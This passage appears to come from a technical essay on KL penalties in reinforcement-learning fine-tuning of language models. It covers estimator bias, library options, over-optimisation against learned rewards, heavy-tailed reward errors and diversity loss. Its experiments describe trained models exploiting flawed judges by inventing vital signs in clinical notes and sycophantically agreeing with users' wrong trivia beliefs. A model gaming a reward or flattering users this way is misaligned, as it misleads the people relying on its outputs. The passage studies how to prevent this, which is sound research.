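k3 in the loss has also trained successful models. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, followed the GRPO recipe. Its success proves that the biased term is compatible with good results. It doesn't tell us whether a correct term would have done better, because there is no matching run with one.

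Success on problems with checkable answers is weak evidence about training with a learned reward model, where too much drift from the reference policy can lower the true quality of responses. In that setting, a penalty that restrains the policy too little on some prompts could seriously harm quality, and none of these experiments measures that harm.

Some developers also keep the penalty for long runs. ProRL, for example, uses k2 in the loss and periodically resets the reference model. Liu and colleagues credit the resets with solving the performance problem that led others to drop the penalty, and the KL term with preventing overfitting during a long run. Each reset also allows the trained model to drift further from the original.

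### Settings in common libraries

Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct among the projects affected by the errors they describe. Shah and colleagues list which options in three other libraries put k1 in the reward.

| Library | Options |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

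They add that Prime-RL, a fourth library, seems to have removed its KL loss entirely. OpenRLHF also offers k2 in the loss, an option that Liu and colleagues report having contributed. Developers should turn off any separate KL loss they don't intend to use, because leaving k3 in the loss while adding k1 to the reward would apply two different penalties at once.

Changing these options isn't enough if the trainer still divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, because groups of all-correct responses still cause the problem described earlier. Liu and colleagues suggest setting a minimum standard deviation, such as 0.1. If the penalties in such a group have a standard deviation of 0.003, that minimum reduces the typical advantage from about 1 to 0.03.

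Libraries rename options and change defaults, so developers should check the option names against their installed version and then test the gradient itself. A convenient test uses the two-response example. The developer sets the policy's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 and the reference model's to 0.5 each, turns the reward off, and averages the penalty's gradient over both responses, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The correct gradient for the example's single parameter is 0.222. A result of 0.300 means the code differentiates k3, and zero means it differentiates k1. A similar test with two-token responses shows whether the code leaves out the effect of the first token on later drift.

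## How much reward does a biased estimator lose for a given drift, and is the exact optimum worth having?

To measure how much reward a biased estimator loses, we have to compare policies with the same drift from the reference model. In the three-answer example at β = 0.2, the policy trained with k3 in the loss has an expected reward of 0.803, compared with 0.574 for the exponential tilt, but it has also drifted 2.99 nats, compared with 1.35. A tilt with a smaller β would drift further and have a higher expected reward too.

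### Comparing methods at equal drift

For a fair comparison, a developer trains each method at several values of β, then measures each trained model's average reward and total drift, KL(π‖π_ref), on fresh responses to held-out prompts. The drift estimate should use k1 over whole responses, whatever KL estimate the training loss uses. Plotting reward against drift gives a curve for each method, and the method with the higher curve at a given drift is better there. The four values of β that Shah and colleagues tried would be enough for a rough plot.

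The table does this for the three-answer example with k3 in the loss. The last column gives the reward of the exponential tilt with the same drift, which is the highest reward any policy can earn at that drift.

| β used with k3 | Reward with k3 | Drift (nats) | Best reward at that drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.072 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.512 | 1.283 | 0.562 |
| 0.2 | 0.803 | 2.990 | 0.838 |
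| 0.1 | 0.901 | 3.707 | 0.922 |

The tilt that matches k3's drift of 2.99 nats has β of about 0.129. It gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, while k3 gives them 0.76, 0.08 and 0.16. k3 makes A more likely but leaves too much probability on the worthless answer C, so its reward is 0.035 lower. A tilt could reach k3's reward of 0.803 with a drift of 2.73 nats, about 0.26 less than k3 uses.

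There is an exact formula for this loss. Let π̂ be the policy that a biased method settles on, and let π_β′ be the tilt with the same drift. The earlier identity for the penalised objective holds for both policies, and subtracting one from the other cancels the drift terms:

reward lost at equal drift = β′ KL(π̂‖π_β′)

Here the divergence between the two policies is 0.27 nats, and 0.129 × 0.27 = 0.035.

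Losses of this size are easy to miss in an experiment. At the k3 policy, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 2.4 nats, so 100 sampled responses estimate the drift with a standard error of 0.24 nats. Near this point on the frontier, an error of that size shifts the reward comparison by about 0.03, nearly as much as the loss itself. With 10,000 responses, the shift falls to about 0.003.

### Why two answers can't show a loss

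With two answers, the probability of the better one describes the whole policy. Drift rises steadily as that probability increases from its reference value, so only one policy with a given drift makes the better answer more likely than the reference does. Any method that reaches that drift while raising the reward therefore produces the tilted policy, and π̂ equals π_β′. That policy may be at the wrong point on the frontier, but a different β would correct this.

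The same holds for a single prompt with many answers and a reward of 0 or 1, but not across prompts. Suppose the reference model solves half of the prompts 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. At β = 0.2, k3 reaches success rates of 91.0% and 80.2%, for an average reward of 0.856 and an average drift of 1.80 nats. Tilting every prompt with the same β, about 0.175, gives the same average drift and an average reward of 0.876. The k3 policy puts too little of its drift into the easier prompts, where an extra nat would add more reward.

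These examples suggest that the bias in k3 reduces reward by a few per cent at equal drift. The larger practical effect is that β no longer produces the drift the developer expects. At β = 0.2, the policy drifts more than twice as far as intended. The extra drift would be worthwhile with a perfect reward, but may not be with a learned reward model.

### When the reward is wrong

Suppose A is an exploit that the reward model scores 1 but whose true value is 0. B has a true value of 0.5, and C has a true value of 0. The expected true value under the reference model is 0.095. As β falls, the tilt first moves probability from C to B, and expected true value rises to 0.258 at a drift of 1 nat. Probability then moves to A, and expected true value falls to 0.138 at 2.99 nats and to zero at the end of the frontier, even though the measured reward rises throughout.

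With k3 in the loss, the exploit takes over much sooner. True value is only 0.038 at β = 0.2, and no choice of β raises it above 0.139. But if B is the overrated answer and only A has true value, k3 does better, achieving a true value of 0.765 at 2.99 nats, compared with 0.700 for the tilt. The tilt achieves the highest measured reward for a given drift, but this doesn't guarantee a higher true value.

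Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in trained language models in 2022. They used proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and described the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the drift. For reinforcement learning, they fitted

gold score = d (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy peaked at almost the same drift as a smaller one.

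They found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given drift, as it should, but brought no measurable gain in gold score, so the extra proxy reward apparently did not reflect better responses. If that result holds beyond their one setup, correcting a biased gradient could move a policy closer to the measured frontier without improving its responses.

They also warn against using drift to compare very different methods. Best-of-n sampling, an alternative to reinforcement learning, draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its drift is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, and it gets far more reward per nat than reinforcement learning does. Training also adds drift by changing the policy in ways unrelated to the reward. Two models with equal drift may therefore have exploited the reward model to very different degrees,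 so the plot should also show a trusted measure of true quality where one exists.

### How much drift the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the KL budget is K, and the reward model is trained on M comparisons.

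The budget gives the first limit. We know that no policy earns more than V + βK, for any β. For normal rewards V is the mean plus σ²/(2β), and choosing β to make the bound as tight as possible gives

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2K)

The data give the second. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to a given prompt. Nothing is known about the rest, so the policy can do no better than to pick the best of the relevant ones. The best of n normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n), and Aouad and colleagues obtain

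gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The smaller limit applies. Once K passes roughly log(pM), more drift can't add true reward and only raises the risk of over-optimising. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, of extra budget. The rule doesn't give the budget for a particular dataset, because nobody knows p.

To test the dependence on M, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached by best-of-n sampling or an exponential tilt. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which logarithmic form fits better for that proxy.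 For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy in these experiments. They approximated the tilt by reweighting 8,192 reference responses to each prompt, which also caps the drift at log 8,192, or about 9 nats. The results therefore describe the exact optimum for an imperfect reward, and an actual training run may do worse.

The square-root law gives a rough estimate of how much reward a biased estimator loses. When the budget is the tighter limit, wasting 9% of the drift loses about 4.5% of the gain. The rewards in the three-answer example aren't normally distributed, but the loss is close to this estimate. There, k3 wastes 0.26 of 2.99 nats and loses 4.8% of the gain over the reference model. Once the data are the tighter limit, using drift more efficiently doesn't increase the gain, and stopping at the right drift matters more.

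### When a small drift is no protection

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can stay within a small KL budget of the reference model and still go badly wrong if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. If the measured reward is the true value plus an error X, the error is heavy-tailed when the probability that X exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0.

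They first prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, any target M and any drift ε > 0, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence below ε from the original. A further theorem extends this to language models. If true value is light-tailed, a policy whose drift approaches zero can gain no true value, so its measured reward may grow without limit while its responses are no better than the reference model's.

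The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of errors above t to c/t. Those errors are at least t in size, so they add at least c to the average reward. The cost in drift is about

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(X > t)]

With a heavy tail, −log P(X > t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost vanishes as t rises.

For example, suppose the error in the measured reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² under the reference model. A policy copies the reference model except that 0.1% of its responses have errors above 10,000. Those errors average 20,000, so the measured reward rises by about 20, while the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.011 nats. Raising the threshold to 1,000,000 and cutting the share to 0.001% gives the same rise with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. If the error instead exceeded x with probability e^(−x), raising the measured reward by 10 this way would require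 about 10 nats at any high threshold.

With heavy-tailed rewards, the normalising constant Z is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no exact optimum. Kwa and colleagues stress that the low-drift policies in their theorem are only one of many families that score highly, and that training may find others. A KL target wouldn't rule out bad policies, because a policy can raise its measured reward by making its exploits more severe without making them more frequent.

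Light-tailed error is much safer. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the tilt's true value grows without bound as β falls. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured seems to contradict this, but they had pointed out that a simple kind of independent noise could not produce a decline, so something else must have been at work in their reward models. Kwa and colleagues also expect the independence assumption to fail in practice. An exploit like answer A, whose error is large because its true value is low, violates this assumption.

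Kwa and colleagues found no heavy tails in the open reward models they examined. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have added 13.4 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the models had at most 7 billion parameters.

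Bounding the reward prevents a small drift from raising the average reward by a large amount. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a drift of K nats can raise the average by at most √(K/2), which is about 0.07 for 0.01 nats. Checkers that return 0 or 1 meet this condition automatically, and developers can make a reward model meet it by clipping or squashing its output.

### Labelling the responses that training will favour

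Another option is to repair the reward before optimising against it, but the harmful errors are rare under the reference model. If A is the exploit in the three-answer example, eight labelled responses from the reference model include A at least once only 7.7% of the time, compared with 95.6% for eight from the tilt at β = 0.2.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (October 2026) turns this into a method called envelope sampling. A developer has a cheap judge and can afford expert labels for a few responses. The method selects which responses to label, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge before the final training begins.

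The theory behind it resembles the earlier bound for biased gradients, because an error in the reward moves the tilt in the same way as an error in a response's weight. Let ρ be the distribution that supplies the labelled responses. The shortfall in the true penalised objective is at most

(1/2β) · C · Var_ρ(true reward − corrected reward)

C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any policy that training might produce to its probability under ρ. If training favours a response that ρ almost never produces, C is very large, and a small measured error guarantees little.

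To keep C small, envelope sampling covers every reward function within a set distance of the judge. It assigns each response the highest probability that any of the corresponding tilts would give it, then rescales these values to sum to one. The resulting distribution minimises the worst-case C. In practice, the developer trains a first policy against the uncorrected judge, samples from it, and keeps rare responses more often than common ones. The extra weight on rare responses matters when the judge overrates several bad responses by different amounts, because the first policy would mostly produce the worst of them.

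One experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger language model, standing in for physicians, labelled eight notes, and another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's instructions.

| After 128 updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
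| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels from the base model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but the trained model's notes were barely better than the untrained model's.

In the second experiment, the user stated a wrong belief about each trivia question, and the judge rewarded agreement. The model's error rate was 3.1% before training and 37.7% under the tilt against the uncorrected judge. Correcting the judge with 256 labels from the base model left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels from the envelope brought it down to 2.1%. This experiment allowed only two answers per question and computed the tilt exactly.

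The guarantee assumes that the final policy is the tilt. A trainer with k3 in the loss favours rare high-scoring responses more strongly than the tilt does, so labels chosen for the tilt may not cover the responses it favours. An unbiased gradient therefore also lets a developer predict which responses training will favour and check the reward on them first.

### Concentration at the exact optimum

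The exact optimum may not be what a developer wants, even with a correct reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the loss of variety seen after reinforcement learning is often the correct solution to the stated problem. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the exact optimum at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward one about 10⁴³ times as likely. A reward model's scores are rarely accurate to 0.1, so at that β the policy would discard good responses because of noise in the scores.

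When the rewards are equal, the tilt keeps the reference model's proportions. If one correct response starts out much more likely than the others, GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too, because they require all high-reward responses to have high probability. That is a demanding standard, since the tilt leaves the variety among correct answers as it was in the reference model.

Dropping the KL penalty does not solve the problem. With one logit per response and a reward of 0 or 1, the gradient of expected reward with respect to a correct response's logit is that response's probability times the policy's failure rate. If one correct solution is ten times as likely as another, its logit therefore rises ten times as fast. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses this process without a KL term and finds that the correct solution that starts out most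 likely eventually takes all the probability, even though all correct solutions earn the same reward. An exact KL penalty prevents this, because at the only stationary point where every response has nonzero probability, correct solutions have the same relative probabilities as under the reference policy.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method picks a correct response z that the reference model finds likely, and gives every other good response y a bonus of β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]. The bonus cancels the reference model's preference, so all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. At β = 0.2, a response one-tenth as likely as z under the reference model gets a bonus of 0.46. They report more varied outputs with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The method relies on an accurate reward, because a flawed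 response that passes the checker would also get the bonus, which is larger for rarer responses.

Variety also matters across prompts. Liu studies a policy that chooses among solution strategies shared by all prompts, where each strategy is the only one that solves certain prompts. Any change that raises the average success rate must then lower success on some prompt. Suppose one strategy solves 80% of the prompts, another solves the remaining 20%, and the policy starts by using each half the time. If training makes the policy use the first strategy 90% of the time, the average chance of solving a prompt in one attempt rises from 50% to 74%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts falls from 99.6% to 91.4%. The result depends on prompts sharing strategies, because if each prompt had its own policy, the exact gradient would never lower success on any of them.

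### Minority preferences

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make a related criticism about questions where people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer a to answer b, and the reward model fits this exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a reward difference of log 1.5. The tilt divides that difference by β. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or 58 to 1, and the policy gives the minority's answer 1.7% of the time. Any preference the reference model has between the answers also carries over to the policy.

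They call the extreme case preference collapse. Collecting more data can't fix it, because it occurs even with a perfect reward model. Their alternative drops the reference model and adds the policy's entropy to the reward. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the 60–40 split exactly.

Without a reference model, however, gibberish strings also receive probability, so the practical version of the method restricts the policy to responses that resemble natural language. The measured KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. An improvement was expected because the method optimises for this measure.

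It seems reasonable for a model to match a split of opinion on matters of taste. But if 40% of raters prefer a factual error, a model that matched the split would be wrong 40% of the time, so the tilt's tendency to favour the majority answer is an advantage.

### Could the accidental penalty be better?

The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which k3 applies by accident, answers some of these criticisms. It keeps the probability of every response above a floor, and Lambert relays the finding that it predicts forgetting. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), stops models from finding reasoning paths that the reference model rarely takes, and that the forward KL allows them. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also attributes part of the decline in success when a model gets many attempts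 to the usual penalty, and recommends other divergences.

The evidence on accuracy is less favourable to the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that KL(π‖π_ref) worked better on mathematics, probably because the forward KL kept the policy too random. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) calls the forward KL too weak on sampled tokens because it adds a positive bonus to each one. Part of that bonus is a constant with no average effect, but the relative penalty for an over-used token does level off at β.

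A forward-KL penalty does not necessarily spread probability widely. The intuition that it does comes from fitting a policy to a target distribution by minimising the forward KL, which, according to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), keeps more variety but also puts probability on low-reward responses. GX-Chen and colleagues show that using the forward KL as a penalty is a different problem, and that its solution can also concentrate probability. When rewards are equal, this solution keeps the reference proportions, just as the tilt does.

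The most serious objection is that the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), does little to prevent exploits. It preserves the responses that the reference model gives often but hardly discourages those it almost never gives, which is where a learned reward is least reliable. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to a response that the reference model produces once in a billion attempts. KL(π‖π_ref) rises by 0.15 nats, and would rise further if the response were rarer. KL(π_ref‖π) rises by only 0.01 nats, however rare the response is.

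A developer who wants the floor can add it deliberately by putting both k2 and k3 in the loss with separate weights. The table compares the resting policies for the 60–40 question and for a one-in-a-million exploit that scores 1 while everything else scores 0.

| Weights | Minority answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on KL(π‖π_ref) | 11.6% | 0.015% |
| 0.2 on KL(π_ref‖π) | 18.9% | 80% |
| 0.1 on each | 16.5% | 0.8% |

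With both penalties, the minority answer keeps most of the protection that the forward KL gives it, and the policy rarely uses the exploit. The 80% is an equilibrium that a run reaches only if it samples the exploit.
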